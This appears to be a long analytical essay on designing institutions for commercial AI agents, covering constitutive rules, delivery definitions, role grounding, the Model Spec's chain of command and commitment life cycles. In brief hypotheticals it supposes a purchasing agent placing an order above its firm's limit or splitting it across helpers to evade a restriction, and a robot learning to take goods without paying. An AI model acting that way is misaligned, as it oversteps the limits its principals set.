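Adapted to the purchase, the rules for a sale could look like this, where *obl* stands for an obligation with a deadline:

```
message(buyerAgent, accept, offer) generates acceptance(buyer, offer)
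    if open(offer), registered(buyerAgent, buyer)

acceptance(buyer, offer) initiates sale(buyer, supplier),
    obl(handOver(supplier, goods), monday)

acceptance(buyer, offer) terminates open(offer)
```

1. *An event occurs.* The buyer's agent sends "accept".
2. *A constitutive rule fires.* The offer is open and the agent is on the register as the buyer's, so an acceptance occurs at the same instant as the message. King adds a further condition, that the institution must currently give acceptances the power to take effect. A marketplace could withdraw that power during an outage.
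3. *An institutional fact begins.* From the next state on, there is a sale, and the offer is no longer open.
4. *A norm becomes active.* The supplier now has to hand over the goods by Monday. If it does so before or at the deadline, the institution generates a discharge event. If the deadline comes first, it generates a violation event, and other rules can attach consequences to that.

Whether an event counts as an institutional act depends heavily on its context. If the buyer's agent sends "accept" twice because of a network error, the second message has no effect, since the offer has closed. The register that ties an agent to a firm is part of grounding roles, which needs separate design work.

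It also matters which event a rule attaches to. In a teaching example by De Vos, a raw "sale" event generates an institutional sale only if the seller has the goods and the buyer has the money, and the institutional sale then creates the duties to transfer and to pay. However, the code starts the contract from the raw event, without checking those conditions. Read literally, the code gives a buyer with no money a contract that imposes no duties on either party. This may be a harmless simplification on a slide, but a live marketplace would end up with such contracts on its ledger.

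### Whether "accept" binds the company

Suppose the buyer's agent sends "accept" on Thursday for the 90 units at 10 each. On Friday, before the supplier has shipped anything, a competitor offers the same parts at 8. The firms could have agreed on either of two rules:

- *Agent rule*: "accept" from the buyer's registered agent counts as the buyer's acceptance.
- *Confirmation rule*: "accept" counts as the buyer's acceptance only once an employee in purchasing has confirmed it.

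Under the agent rule, the sale took place on Thursday. The buyer owes 900, and if it also takes the cheaper offer, it will own 180 units. Under the confirmation rule, there is no sale yet because there has been no confirmation. The buyer can withdraw and pay 720 elsewhere, and the supplier has no claim even if it has already set the parts aside.

The confirmation rule gives the buyer a free option at the supplier's expense, even though it looks cautious. A supplier could reasonably ask that an offer lapse if nobody confirms it within an hour.

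The UN Commission on International Trade Law (UNCITRAL) addressed the same problem in its Model Law on Automated Contracting, adopted in July 2024. The UN Information Service (2024) describes the law as covering AI and transactions between machines. Article 7 attributes an automated system's action according to the procedure the parties agreed on. If they agreed on none, it attributes the action to the person who uses the system to take it. A party cannot deny attribution solely because the outcome was unexpected, so a buyer that deployed a purchasing agent cannot disown an order on that ground alone.

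But attribution determines only whose act it was. Under the same article, other law determines the legal consequences, so an "accept" message can be the buyer's act without concluding a sale. The first rule in the code above combines these two questions. A careful designer would split it into one rule that attributes the message to the buyer and another that states the message's effect.

The earlier UN texts on electronic commerce did not deal with autonomous actions by AI, as Kern points out, and a model law has no force until a country enacts it. The European Law Institute's *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting in Business Transactions* therefore offer a quicker route. Firms can put these terms, which come from a joint project with UNCITRAL, into a framework contract, or a marketplace can put them into its conditions. The three firms would then write the rule for "accept"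 themselves.

### Whether arrival counts as delivery

International trade already has two standard definitions of when goods count as delivered. Both are Incoterms, delivery terms published by the International Chamber of Commerce. The chamber's training arm, the ICC Academy, explains the difference. Under DAP ("delivered at place"), the buyer handles unloading, and the risk of loss passes to the buyer at the named destination. Under DPU ("delivered at place unloaded"), delivery includes unloading, so the seller bears the risk until the goods are off the truck.

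Suppose the road closure delays the truck by only a few hours. It reaches the buyer's gate at 17:40 on Wednesday, 20 minutes before the deadline, but the loading bay is full. Staff unload the truck on Thursday morning, after rain has ruined ten of the 90 units. The carrier's agent believes it has delivered on time, so it sends no notice of delay.

| Time | Event | Arrival at the gate counts as delivery | Unloading counts as delivery |
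|---|---|---|---|
| Wednesday 17:40 | The truck stops at the gate | The carrier has delivered, and the risk passes to the buyer | No institutional effect |
| Wednesday 17:50 | The tracking record shows unloading on Thursday | No institutional effect | The duty to give notice begins |
| Wednesday 18:00 | The deadline passes | No institutional effect | The carrier is in breach |
| Wednesday 21:50 | Four hours have passed without notice | No institutional effect | The carrier owes the buyer 45 |
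| Overnight | Rain ruins ten units | The buyer bears a loss of 100 | The supplier bears a loss of 100 |
| Thursday 9:00 | Staff unload the truck | No institutional effect | The carrier delivers 80 good units, late |

Both columns have the same events and the same norms, except for one norm. The contract as drafted requires the carrier to give notice when the tracking record shows "arrival" after Wednesday, but this truck arrived on Wednesday. Firms that choose the unloading rule have to replace "arrival" with "delivery" in that norm, as the table assumes. Otherwise the carrier could deliver late without owing notice.

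The unloading rule produces an odd result here, because the buyer's own full bay caused the delay. The freight specialist Bob Ronai discusses trucks that have to wait at the border or at the buyer's premises, and recommends that the sales contract deal with such delays in advance. The context part of the rule is the natural place to do so. Unloading could count as delivery in general. To make each firm responsible for the delays it can prevent, arrival could count instead if the truck is ready to unload before the deadline and the warehouse turns it away.

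### Words with no fixed extension

The firms can settle what counts as "delivery" by choosing among a few observable events. "Conforming", "reasonable" and "fair" are harder because there is no fixed set of things they apply to. Parties often leave such words in a contract because they could not agree on anything more exact. Whoever writes the constitutive rule then decides for them what the words cover, perhaps without noticing.

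King uses a real case of institutions governing other institutions to show how much can depend on this. In 2006, the European Union's Data Retention Directive required member states to make phone and internet companies store metadata, such as the time and place of a call. Britain complied in 2009. The directive was subject to the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights, which protects privacy and requires fair processing of personal data. In 2014, the European Court of Justice annulled the directive for violating the Charter.

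The Charter doesn't mention phone records. To connect the two texts, King adds constitutive rules to the Charter, based partly on the court's reasoning:

- Storing communications metadata counts as storing personal data.
- Storing personal data counts as non-consensual processing, in the context that the person has not consented.
- An obligation to process data without consent counts as unfair processing.

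Software can now start from the directive's storage requirement, follow the chain upwards and report that the requirement amounts to unfair processing, which the Charter forbids. If the person consents, the second rule no longer applies and this particular violation disappears. The outcome depends on which rules are chosen, and that choice is the only step that isn't mechanical.

The directive requires companies to pass data to the authorities "without undue delay". In a smaller choice, King takes this to mean one month and gives the British regulations the same deadline, so the two agree. If King had taken it to mean one week and kept the British deadline at one month, Britain would have been in breach.

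The same problem could arise in the delivery contract. Suppose the marketplace forbids its members from imposing "unreasonable" charges. The late charge of 45 is 5% of the order. If any charge above 10% counts as unreasonable under the marketplace's rules, the clause is allowed, but if the threshold is 3%, the clause breaks those rules even though the carrier agreed to it.

King argues that formal rules let a legislator predict what a court will decide, provided both use the same rules, including the same unwritten interpretations of concepts. For a word like "fair", most of the effort goes into agreeing on the interpretation, especially when the parties come from different societies.

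### Lists, judges, purposes and appeals

A fixed list is the easiest option to automate. The firms could define "conforming" as the right part number, dimensions within 0.1 millimetres of the drawing and no visible rust. All three agents can then predict the answer, and nobody can adjust it after a change in price. But lists miss cases. *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (2026) gives the rule that taking an item from a shop without paying counts as stealing, unless the person is the manager. A drafter could add exceptions for a customer who runs out during a fire alarm and for one who comes back to pay, and there would always be more to add. Lists work best where disputes are frequent, small and similar.

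Alternatively, the rule can rely on a judge, such as "goods that the inspector approves count as conforming". A program can apply this rule just as precisely, and the inspector can pass a part with a harmless scratch that no list covered. But the firms have to pay for inspections and cannot be sure of the result beforehand. A language model could judge every shipment cheaply, but the supplier would want to know whether the buyer had chosen the model, and the buyer would worry that the supplier's agent could word its evidence to sway the model.

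A purpose test asks whether an event does what the status is for. Cunha, Hübner and de Brito (2021), in *Coupling purposes with status-functions in artificial institutions*, propose recording such purposes, but to help agents find the actions they need rather than to test events. In their example, a bookshop's rule counts a transfer as "pay". Because "pay" is only a label, an agent programmed to look for "remit" or "repay" cannot find the action. Four agents have the same goal but express it as "have a book", "get a book", "obtenir a book" and "ter a book", and the shop would need a separate rule for each agent's vocabulary. Cunha and colleagues instead link the status "pay" to the purpose of having a book, in a document separate from the constitutive rules. When a new agent joins, the developer updates that document and leaves the rules unchanged.

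Cunha and colleagues did not implement the model, and the vocabulary problem is less pressing now that language models can match words with similar meanings, such as "remit" and "pay". The recorded purpose may be more useful for disputes, a use they don't discuss. Suppose the contract states that the purpose of delivery is to put the buyer in control of usable goods. In the case of the flooded warehouse, a judge can then count unloading next door as delivery, although the address is wrong. A truck locked outside the gate overnight would not count, because the buyer would not control the goods.

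However, the firms may not share a purpose. For the carrier, the purpose of delivery is to free the truck for its next job, and by that standard the truck outside the gate should have counted as a delivery. In Cunha and colleagues' model, a developer writes down the purposes and the agents do not negotiate them, so the firms could still disagree about which purpose the developer should choose. An agent with an interest in the outcome also has more room to argue about whether an event serves a purpose than about whether it is on a list.

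An appeal lets the firms use a cheap method first and an expensive one only when somebody objects. It needs a time limit, because the supplier can't be sure of keeping the 900 until the limit passes. It also needs a minimum amount, because it isn't worth paying an arbitrator 200 to settle a dispute over 45. To decide whether a shipment is "conforming", the firms could sensibly use a list for ordinary shipments and an inspector for cases the list doesn't settle. The inspector would work from a written purpose, and either side could appeal within two days if enough money was at stake.

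### Who has the authority to classify conduct

All three firms have an interest in how the institution classifies events. If the price of the parts falls to 8 after the sale, the buyer can save 180 by declaring the goods non-conforming and buying elsewhere. If the rule lets the buyer's agent decide whether the goods conform, the agent has an incentive to do this, even if it is usually honest.

Besides naming a neutral judge, the rules have to state what a ruling does. If the inspector's approval *counts as* conformity, the goods conform until an appeal reverses the ruling, even if the inspector made a mistake. If the approval is only *evidence* of conformity, the buyer can reopen the question at any time. Current systems use the first kind of rule. In *Governance-Aware Vector Subscriptions for Multi-Agent Knowledge Ecosystems* (2026), text that passes review counts as validated knowledge,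 and other agents can then receive notifications about it. *Where Reliability Lives* (2026) calls the adjudication in its institution for AI agents "constitutive rather than supervisory". This kind of rule makes the current status clear to everyone, but it also means that errors take effect immediately.

An institution also needs rules about who may change its definitions. King treats a change of rule as another institutional act. For example, a parliament's vote counts as enacting a law, but typing a new sentence into the statute book does not. Some institutions also forbid retroactive changes, as the US Constitution does for laws. The three firms should adopt a similar ban, so that nobody can change what counts as "delivery" for a truck already at the gate. The rules on amendments determine whose consent a change requires.

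In the approaches described so far, the designer decides who has authority, but an agent that joins an existing group may have to find this out for itself. The legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and the political scientist Barry Weingast argued in 2012 that a group can keep order without police if it has a *classification institution*, such as a chief or a court, that publicly sorts conduct into punishable and not punishable. Ordinary members do the punishing, and the shared classification leads them to punish the same conduct. Nobody gains by using a private classification as long as everyone else follows the shared one.

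*Normative Modules* (Sarkar, Blair and colleagues, 2024), which Hadfield co-wrote, tested whether a language-model agent could learn whom a group obeys. The agent, running on GPT-4, joined a simulated village with five kinds of fruit. Chieftains announced which fruit everyone should pick, while scripted villagers picked fruit and criticised those who picked the wrong one. The agent was told only that it should "be a good citizen". For each possible action, its normative module made it predict whether the villagers would criticise the action and whether each chieftain would. A learning algorithm then gave more weight to the chieftains whose judgements matched the villagers'.

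In one experiment, a single chieftain called for apples and the villagers ignored the call. With one villager, the agent with the module still wrongly picked apples, but with five it almost stopped. An agent without the module kept picking many apples despite the villagers' criticism. In another experiment, the villagers obeyed one of several chieftains. The agent with the module picked that chieftain's fruit at least 90% of the time in every setting, while the agent without it often failed to settle on the right fruit, especially when few villagers could criticise it.

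Sarkar and colleagues ran each setting only three times, using a model now several generations old. The villagers followed fixed scripts, and the researchers did not examine what would motivate real agents to criticise each other. The results show that an agent can learn what has authority from other agents' reactions, which would help a newcomer in a market with unwritten customs.

But "authoritative" in this experiment means only that the villagers follow a chieftain, whether or not the chieftain has a right to be followed. If every carrier in a market treats a stamp at the gate as delivery, a newcomer with such a module would learn to do the same, even under a contract that requires unloading. A few colluding agents could also create a false authority by criticising everyone who ignores it. An agent acting under a written contract should therefore take the judge's identity from the contract,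 and use what it learns from others' reactions only if the contract doesn't name a judge.

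## Defining roles and matching them to capabilities

When a contract names "the inspector" as judge, somebody still has to choose an agent to fill that role. The choice can be wrong no matter how intelligent the agent is. For example, the best available model cannot report where the truck is without a login to the tracking record.

### What kind of thing a role is

A formal ontology describes in logic which kinds of things exist and how they relate, so that separate software systems can share the description. DOLCE, the Descriptive Ontology for Linguistic and Cognitive Engineering, is a widely used general ontology from the early 2000s. *Social Roles and their Descriptions* (Masolo, Ferrario and colleagues, 2004) laid the basis for its treatment of roles. The paper treats roles and the social conventions that define them as things that exist, alongside people and trucks. A program can then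 state facts about the carrier role even while nobody holds it.

Borgo, Ferrario and colleagues (2023), in *DOLCE*, set out the definition. They write CF(*a*, *r*, *t*) for "at time *t*, role *r* classifies *a*", meaning that *a* holds the role. A concept is a role if it has two properties:

- It is *anti-rigid*. Anything that holds it also exists at some time without holding it: CF(*a*, *r*, *t*) → ∃*t*′ (PRE(*a*, *t*′) ∧ ¬CF(*a*, *r*, *t*′)), where PRE means "is present".
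- It is *founded*. Its definition relies on another concept, whose instances are external to the role's holders. A carrier, for example, needs a customer whose goods it carries.

Being a program is not a role, because a program cannot stop being one and still exist. Being asleep is temporary, but its definition involves only the sleeper, so it is not a role either.

Borgo and his co-authors give the example of a school where Mr. Potter, the teacher of class 2C, resigns at the start of the spring break and Mrs. Bumblebee takes over when it ends. During the break, 2C has no teacher, but the role still exists because the school and the class that define it do. A student, Mary, also leaves at the start of the break and another, John, joins after it, but nobody would say that John replaced Mary. The teacher role can have only one holder at a time, while the student role has many, with no distinction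 between them.

Like the teacher's role, the carrier's role and its duties continue when no one fills the role. Suppose the carrier shuts down its agent on Tuesday night and installs a new one on Wednesday morning. If the tracking record shows a delay at 2:00 a.m., the four-hour period for giving notice starts even though there is no agent to send the notice. The firms should therefore agree on who fills a vacant role, such as an on-call employee.

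What holds the role also matters. Borgo and colleagues let modellers treat a table as either a kind of object or a role that some object plays, depending on which properties they consider essential. Developers face the same choice with a "carrier agent". If the ledger identifies the carrier with one program, deleting the program also deletes the debtor who owes the buyer 90 units. It is safer to record two roles. The firm holds the carrier role and owes the delivery, while the program holds the role of the firm's representative, which passes to the program that replaces it.

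### Institution, domain and grounding

In *Norms, Institutions, and Robots*, Tomic, Pecora and Saffiotti (2018) developed a way for a program to check whether particular agents can fill particular roles. They needed this because manufacturers do not build robots for one institution, so the same rules have to work with whatever machines and people are present.

Their institution consists of artifacts, roles, actions and norms, written ⟨*Arts*, *Roles*, *Acts*, *Norms*⟩. In football, the artifacts include a ball and two goals, the roles include goalkeeper and referee, and the actions include attacking and defending. Each norm applies a qualifier to one or more triples of a role, an action and an artifact (or a second role). *Obligation norms* state what a role must do, as in must((buyer, pay, seller)). *Modal norms* state where, how or in what order actions are done, as in before((customer,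 pays, money), (waiter, serves, food)). A *cardinality norm* gives the minimum and maximum number of agents for each role.

The actual agents are specified separately, in the *domain*, ⟨*A*, *O*, *B*, *F*, *R*⟩, which consists of agents, physical objects, behaviours, affordances and state variables. An *affordance* is a triple such as (Nao3, play, ball), which means that the robot Nao3 can perform the behaviour "play" with the ball. The state variables record changing facts, such as where the ball is or whether a robot is kicking. Their values over a period of time form a *trajectory*.

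A grounding connects the two levels through three mappings:

| Mapping | In football | In the delivery |
|---|---|---|
| Agents to roles | Tom is the goalkeeper | The carrier's program is the carrier's representative |
| Behaviours to actions | Shooting is attacking | Sending a message through the marketplace is reporting a delay |
| Objects to artifacts | Two trees are the goalposts | The 90 units on the truck are the goods |

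To let robots play under the same norms, the designer replaces only the mappings. For a robot without legs, pushing the ball can count as kicking it.

In the 2018 version, each agent can hold only one role. A supplier with its own trucks would not fit, because its agent is both supplier and carrier. *Robby is Not a Robber (anymore)* (Tomic, Pecora and Saffiotti, 2019) dropped this restriction. Without it, the supplier's agent could also inspect the supplier's own goods, so the designer needs a separate norm about which roles one agent may combine.

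### When a grounding is admissible

A grounding has to meet two conditions, which Tomic and his co-authors together call admissibility. The number of agents in each role must lie within the role's limits. Every obligation norm must also be *executable*. For a norm that obliges a role to perform an act with an artifact, this means:

∀*a* ∈ *A*(role) ∃(*b*, *o*) ∈ *B*(act) × *O*(art) : (*a*, *b*, *o*) ∈ *F*

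Here *A*(role) is the set of agents holding the role, *B*(act) the behaviours that count as the act, and *O*(art) the objects that count as the artifact. In words, each holder of the role must be able to perform at least one of these behaviours with at least one of these objects. If the obligation concerns another role instead of an artifact, an agent in that role takes the object's place.

Each holder of a role must meet the condition on its own. Suppose the carrier assigns its role to both its dispatch program and its driver. The assignment fails because the program cannot drive and the driver cannot query the tracking record, even though together they can do everything the role requires. The designer can split the role into "dispatcher" and "driver", or assign it to the program alone and count "sending out a truck" as delivering.

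The limits on how many agents can fill a role matter when the carrier changes agents. If the minimum and maximum are both one, running the old and new agents side by side for a day exceeds the maximum, and leaving the role empty overnight falls below the minimum. The ontology allows a role to exist unfilled, so the carrier role still exists overnight, but the institution cannot work properly until an agent fills it. For an inspector whom the firms need only in disputes, a minimum of zero and a maximum of one would be enough.

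Tomic and colleagues point out that admissibility is necessary but not sufficient for compliance. A truck that can reach the warehouse may still be unable to do so by Wednesday. They therefore also define *adherence*. The meaning of each norm is a set of trajectories, and a trajectory adheres to the institution if it belongs to all of these sets. For a "must" norm, for example, the set contains the trajectories in which every holder of the role performs a suitable behaviour at least once. To check a recorded trajectory, a program translates each norm into a constraint on the state variables, adds the recorded values, and tests whether the constraints and values are all consistent with one another.

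The basic "must" is too strict for the carrier's duty to give notice, because it would require a delay notice in every trajectory, even when the truck arrives on time. Tomic and his co-authors offer their qualifiers only as examples, so a designer can define another that covers trajectories in which the truck is on time or the notice goes out within four hours.

The other limit is that the check doesn't cover whether an agent can get the information it needs. An agent that can send messages passes the check for reporting delays even if it has no way to learn about them. A designer can expose the problem by adding an obligation to read the tracking record, because the check will then cover that ability too.

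### Robots that trade and play

The 2018 paper demonstrates the checks on a small trade. The domain lists two robots, nao and turtlebot, and a person, Sally. Nao is the buyer and Sally the seller, with one agent allowed in each role. Cash counts as the payment and a battery as the goods. The behaviour "give" counts as paying or as giving goods, depending on who performs it. The paper compares two stories in which nao gives Sally cash and Sally takes it. Sally then hands over the battery in one story and the cash in the other.

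Only the story with the battery adheres to the institution. But returning the cash still satisfies the norm that the seller must give the goods, because the definition of "must" checks only that Sally performed the behaviour "give" and ignores the object. A separate "use" norm rules out the refund by requiring an object that counts as goods. If the designer had written only the obligations, the refund would have been accepted as a delivery. Turtlebot could not have taken either role because the domain gives it no affordances.

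The researchers also tested the framework with physical robots in a children's game. A runner visits letters marked on the floor and says a word beginning with each, while a catcher chases the runner. One robot could follow a player who carried a radio-tag reader but could not travel to a chosen spot, so it could play the catcher but not the runner. Two robots played first. The researchers then let a child take over as runner by changing one entry in the role mapping, without changing the norms.

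The catcher's ability depended partly on the runner, since a child had to wear a shoe containing the reader. Likewise, the carrier cannot deliver unless the buyer opens the gate. The paper's affordances also mistakenly pair the catcher's "follow" behaviour with the tagged floor, whereas the executability condition requires an entry that names the runner. A program applying the condition strictly would have rejected a catcher that worked in practice. Lists of what a firm's agents can do will contain similar errors, leaving out some abilities the agents have and including some they lack, so it is worth having each agent perform the task once before assigning the role.

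### Learning to behave as the role requires

An agent that can fulfil its role may still not do so. In reinforcement learning, an agent tries actions and adjusts its behaviour according to numerical rewards. A robot rewarded only for obtaining a battery may learn to take one from a shop without paying. In the 2019 paper, Tomic and his co-authors instead derive the rewards from the norms. At each step, a program classifies each norm as fulfilled, violated or neutral.

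The simplest scheme gives the robot a reward of 1 once all norms are fulfilled. This provides very little guidance, because early in training the robot almost never reaches that point. Rewarding each norm separately provides more guidance, but the robot can break one norm and still collect the rewards for the rest. A third scheme stops all further rewards after a violation.

The test took place in a simulated shop with 13 items and a cash register. The robot, Robby, had to pick up the right item and pay for it before leaving. In the standard set-up, 162 numbers described everything Robby could sense. An "abstract" version used only 39, because it described in detail only the objects that the grounding made relevant. The abstract robot therefore learns to pick up "the goods" instead of "the battery", and changing the grounding is enough to give it a new target. Tomic and colleagues also applied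 what it had learned in the shop to a simulated factory. They present this as a proof of concept, and they simplified the robot's task considerably, for instance by making grasping an item a single step.

The two papers define the buyer's role differently. In the trade between nao and Sally, the buyer must pay before receiving the goods, while in Robby's shop the buyer must pick up the goods before paying. A robot trained as a buyer in one institution would break the rules of the other. A purchasing agent could make the same mistake if it moved from a marketplace with payment on delivery to one with payment in advance.

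### Ability, permission and power

After training, Robby can still walk out without paying but is less likely to. Whoever assigns a role has to check separately what the agent can do, what the norms allow it to do, and which of its acts the institution recognises.

The forbidden but valid order for 1,200 was a case of power without permission. Sileno, Pascucci and Markovich give smoking as an example of permission without power, since it is allowed in some places but requires no institutional power. They add that digital markets, like access-control systems, enforce their rules mainly in advance, by enabling some transactions and not others. This makes the differences easy to overlook, because a single setting that allows or blocks each action for each agent seems to be enough.

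Here are four assignments in the delivery. The first works, and each of the others fails for a different reason:

| Assignment | Able? | Permitted? | Has the power? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The buyer's agent accepts the supplier's offer of 90 units for 900 | Yes | Yes | Yes | A sale |
| The carrier's agent is to report delays but has no login to the tracking record | No | Yes | Yes | No notice goes out, and the carrier owes the buyer 45 |
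| The carrier's agent hires a rail company, a decision that the carrier reserves for its staff | Yes | No | Yes | The carrier has to pay the rail company, and its agent has broken a norm |
| The buyer's warehouse agent certifies that the goods conform | Yes | Yes | No | Nothing changes, because only the inspector's approval counts as conformity |

Each failure needs a different repair. In the second case, the carrier can give its agent a login. In the third, it can change its policy or have the agent pass such decisions to an employee. For the warehouse agent, the firms would have to change the constitutive rule, or the agent could send its evidence to the inspector. A better camera would not help this agent, whose judgement may already be excellent.

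The failures also leave different traces. The missing notice leaves no message in the ledger. The rail booking appears as a valid contract, and only someone who knows the carrier's internal policy can see the breach. The warehouse agent's certificate may be the most dangerous of the three, because it looks like an approval to anyone who doesn't check who sent it.

Admissibility, as Tomic and his co-authors define it, covers only the "able" column. A program checks prohibitions later, when it tests a trajectory for adherence. Nothing checks power separately, because the mapping from behaviours to actions does not include agents. If sending a certificate counts as approving the goods, it counts no matter who sends it. An institution for commerce must therefore also ensure that, if a role requires its holder to perform an institutional act, some constitutive rule makes that holder's behaviour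 count as the act.

### Roles set by prompts

Companies that use language models usually describe an agent's role in a prompt, with a sentence such as "You are the carrier's logistics assistant", rather than train the agent for it. *LLM-enabled Social Agents* (Gürcan and Challenger, 2026), a conceptual paper without experiments, argues that role labels such as "caregiver" are too abstract to guide how an agent interprets a situation or settles a trade-off. It proposes a *persona description*, which adds details such as traits, values, goals, skills and boundaries under explicit headings.

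Suppose the carrier gives its agent this persona: "You are a punctual and courteous dispatcher. You value honesty and long-term customers. You can track every truck, and you may approve new delivery dates." The agent could then write a gracious message about the road closure, but it would not know that the buyer must be notified within four hours or that failing to do so costs 45. Gürcan and Challenger accept that a persona is not enough. They would add norms, institutional roles with formal responsibilities and authority, models of relationships, and commitments.

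The carrier's prompt also contains two statements that may be false. The agent can track trucks only if somebody has connected it to the tracking record. It can approve a new date only if the rules shared by all three firms give its approval that effect, and the prompt can't set those rules because the buyer and supplier never see it. A firm can use a prompt to set what its own agent is permitted to do, because that concerns only the firm and the agent, but a prompt can't give the agent an ability or an institutional power. The agent may still act as if it had them.

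Gürcan and Challenger prefer personas to institutional role models as the foundation, because formal roles suit open-ended interaction less well. That is plausible for a caregiver or a companion, who meets situations nobody listed. For a delivery, which involves few duties, most of them written down, an institutional role seems the better foundation, with a persona on top for tone and for judgement in cases the contract does not cover. No experiment has settled this yet. They also note that the field lacks shared test data, which makes it hard to tell whether an agent has grasped its role or merely responds well to one particular prompt.

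Their architecture is useful under either view. They divide the persona into a stable core (role, values and responsibilities) and a changing state (current priorities and relationships). Records of norms and commitments stay outside the model, and the system gives the model an up-to-date selection of them before each decision. This fits the idea of a role that outlasts its holder. If the carrier replaces its model overnight, the new model can use the same records and take over the duty to deliver 90 units.

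### The Model Spec as a role structure

An agent often receives instructions from several people, and these can conflict. OpenAI's Model Spec, which describes how the company wants its models to behave, handles this by assigning authority to roles. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), OpenAI sets the boundaries, developers direct applications within them, and users direct the model's work within the limits set by both. OpenAI revised the document on October 29, 2026, and explained in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* that models should use good judgement where instructions don't cover a situation, while remaining faithful to human intent and oversight.

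"Developer" and "user" are roles in the ontological sense. The same employee can be a developer in the morning, when writing the purchasing agent's instructions, and a user in the afternoon, when asking it to order parts. Both roles also depend on something external, since a person is a developer only in relation to some application.

OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains how this *chain of command* works. Every instruction and Spec policy has an authority level, and the higher level prevails when two conflict. Developers and users cannot override the hard rules, such as the one against helping to build a bomb, but they can override the defaults. Hints in the conversation are enough to change the default tone, while overriding truthfulness or objectivity takes an explicit instruction. A user's request for a mocking "roast" generally outranks the default against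 abuse. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the old and new versions and found the hierarchy fundamentally unchanged.

A rule's level determines who has the power to set it aside. OpenAI's October revision moved the rule about controlling and communicating side effects from the top level, "root", to the user level, which formally gave users the power to explicitly override it. Mowshowitz regrets the change but passes on an assessment by Claude Opus, an Anthropic model, that it makes no functional difference, given what users could already do.

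In the delivery, the buyer's firm acts as the developer when it limits its agent to orders of up to 1,000. If an employee, as the user, then asks for an order of 1,200, the firm's limit should prevail. The agent also should not split the order between two helper agents, because the new version rules out using delegation to get around a restriction. The supplier's agent is neither a developer nor a user, so if it writes "confirm by noon", the buyer's agent can consider the request but has no duty to obey it.

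The chain of command ranks the instructions given to one company's models, which is a narrower task than regulating a purchase. The supplier's agent may run on another developer's model, with different guidance. Mowshowitz contrasts the rules of the Model Spec with Anthropic's document for its Claude models, which emphasises character and virtue. The three firms therefore can't assume that their agents will resolve conflicting instructions in the same way. Releasing another firm's debt also requires standing, which a high rank in the chain doesn't confer.

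OpenAI also acknowledges that its models do not yet fully reflect the Spec. Training can lag behind revisions to the Spec. A model can also give the right answers in training for unintended reasons, then behave differently in a new situation. The buyer's agent might therefore still place the order for 1,200, and the sale would be valid.

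## Recording, releasing and amending commitments

A sale creates commitments that remain after the conversation ends. When the road closes, the firms need a record of who owes what, a rule for who can cancel each commitment, and a way to change one without losing track of the others.

### Debtor, creditor, condition and outcome

In the usual notation, which *Using Sub-Optimal Plan Detection to Identify Commitment Abandonment in Discrete Environments* (2019) follows, a commitment has four places: C(debtor, creditor, antecedent, consequent). The antecedent is the condition and the consequent is the outcome. The carrier's commitment looks like this:

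> C(carrier, buyer, *the supplier has handed over the goods*, *90 conforming units are at the warehouse by 18:00 on Wednesday*)

A commitment connects two parties. As King puts it, the creditor expects the outcome and the debtor knows that the creditor expects it. The commitment therefore still holds if the debtor changes its plan. An intention, by contrast, belongs to one agent, which can drop it without asking anybody. If the carrier's agent plans to use the coast road and then picks the motorway, the buyer has no complaint.

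Early standards for agent communication defined messages by the sender's beliefs and intentions, which other firms cannot see. Chopra, Christie and Singh (2025), in *Toolsuite for Implementing Multiagent Systems Based on Communication Protocols*, instead define a message by the commitments it changes. For instance, a "quote" can be the last price at which a share traded or an offer to sell, and only the offer commits anyone. A debtor's actions can still reveal something about its intentions, and the 2019 paper describes a way to monitor them for signs that the debtor has abandoned its commitment. If the carrier's truck heads home before making the delivery, the buyer has good reason to worry, but the carrier still owes the delivery.

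A commitment also differs from an obligation that has no creditor, such as the robots' duty to keep to the right of the path. Neither the formula O(*d*), "the carrier ought to deliver", nor the institutional grammar that structured the contract clause includes a creditor. The difference matters when someone wants to be excused, because the buyer can excuse the carrier from delivering on Wednesday, but no single robot can excuse another from keeping to the right.

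### The life of a commitment

| Step | What happens | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Created | The debtor undertakes the outcome | The carrier's agent accepts the transport order |
| Detached | The condition comes true, so the debtor now owes the outcome outright | The supplier hands over the goods |
| Discharged | The outcome comes true | Staff unload 90 conforming units on Wednesday afternoon |
| Violated | The deadline passes without the outcome | At 18:00 on Wednesday the truck is still on the road |
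| Cancelled | The debtor withdraws | The carrier announces that it will not deliver |
| Released | The creditor gives up its claim | The buyer tells the carrier that it no longer needs the parts |
| Delegated | The debtor passes the work to another agent | The carrier hires a rail company |
| Assigned | The creditor passes its claim to somebody else | The supplier sells its claim to the 900 to a bank |

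*Semantic Web Technology for Agent Communication Protocols* (Berges, Bermúdez and colleagues, 2024) gives rules for two of these steps in the event calculus, a logic for reasoning about what events change. C(x, y, p) is a commitment by a debtor x to a creditor y to bring about p, and CC(x, y, c, p) is one that depends on a condition c. Under the discharge rule, C ends when the debtor causes an event that makes p true. Under the detachment rule, CC turns into C when the creditor causes an event that makes c true.

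Read literally, the detachment rule fails for the delivery. The carrier's creditor is the buyer, but it is the supplier who hands over the goods, so the rule would never apply and the carrier would never owe anything. It also fails in Berges and colleagues' own example, where one agent asks another for the time. The request creates a commitment to answer, conditional on the other agent's acceptance, and the agent that accepts is the debtor. The discharge rule has a similar problem if the rail company delivers in the carrier's place. It is simpler to let the event come from anyone. A fuller set of rules for the delivery could then read:

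```
detach:    if CC(x, y, c, p) holds and an event makes c true,
           end CC(x, y, c, p) and start C(x, y, p)

discharge: if C(x, y, p) holds and an event makes p true,
           end C(x, y, p)

violate:   if C(x, y, p) holds when its deadline passes,
           record a violation and keep C(x, y, p)

release:   if C(x, y, p) or CC(x, y, c, p) holds and someone
           entitled to release it does so, end it

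assign:    if C(x, y, p) holds and y passes the claim to z,
           end C(x, y, p) and start C(x, z, p)
```

The violation rule keeps the commitment in force after the deadline because the buyer probably still wants the parts on Friday. If the ledger closed the entry at the deadline, the seller would no longer be committed to delivering them.

The list has no rule for delegation because the word covers two arrangements. Either the rail company replaces the carrier as debtor, or the carrier remains the buyer's debtor and becomes the rail company's creditor. *A Responsibility-Centered Coordination Mechanism for Decentralized Multi-Agent Systems* (Nguyen, Pham and colleagues, 2026) uses the second arrangement for teams of language-model agents. An agent that delegates a task stays responsible for its own promise and must monitor the helper and find another if the helper fails. The mechanism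 also blocks invalid steps, such as starting work on a request before accepting it or reopening a discharged commitment.

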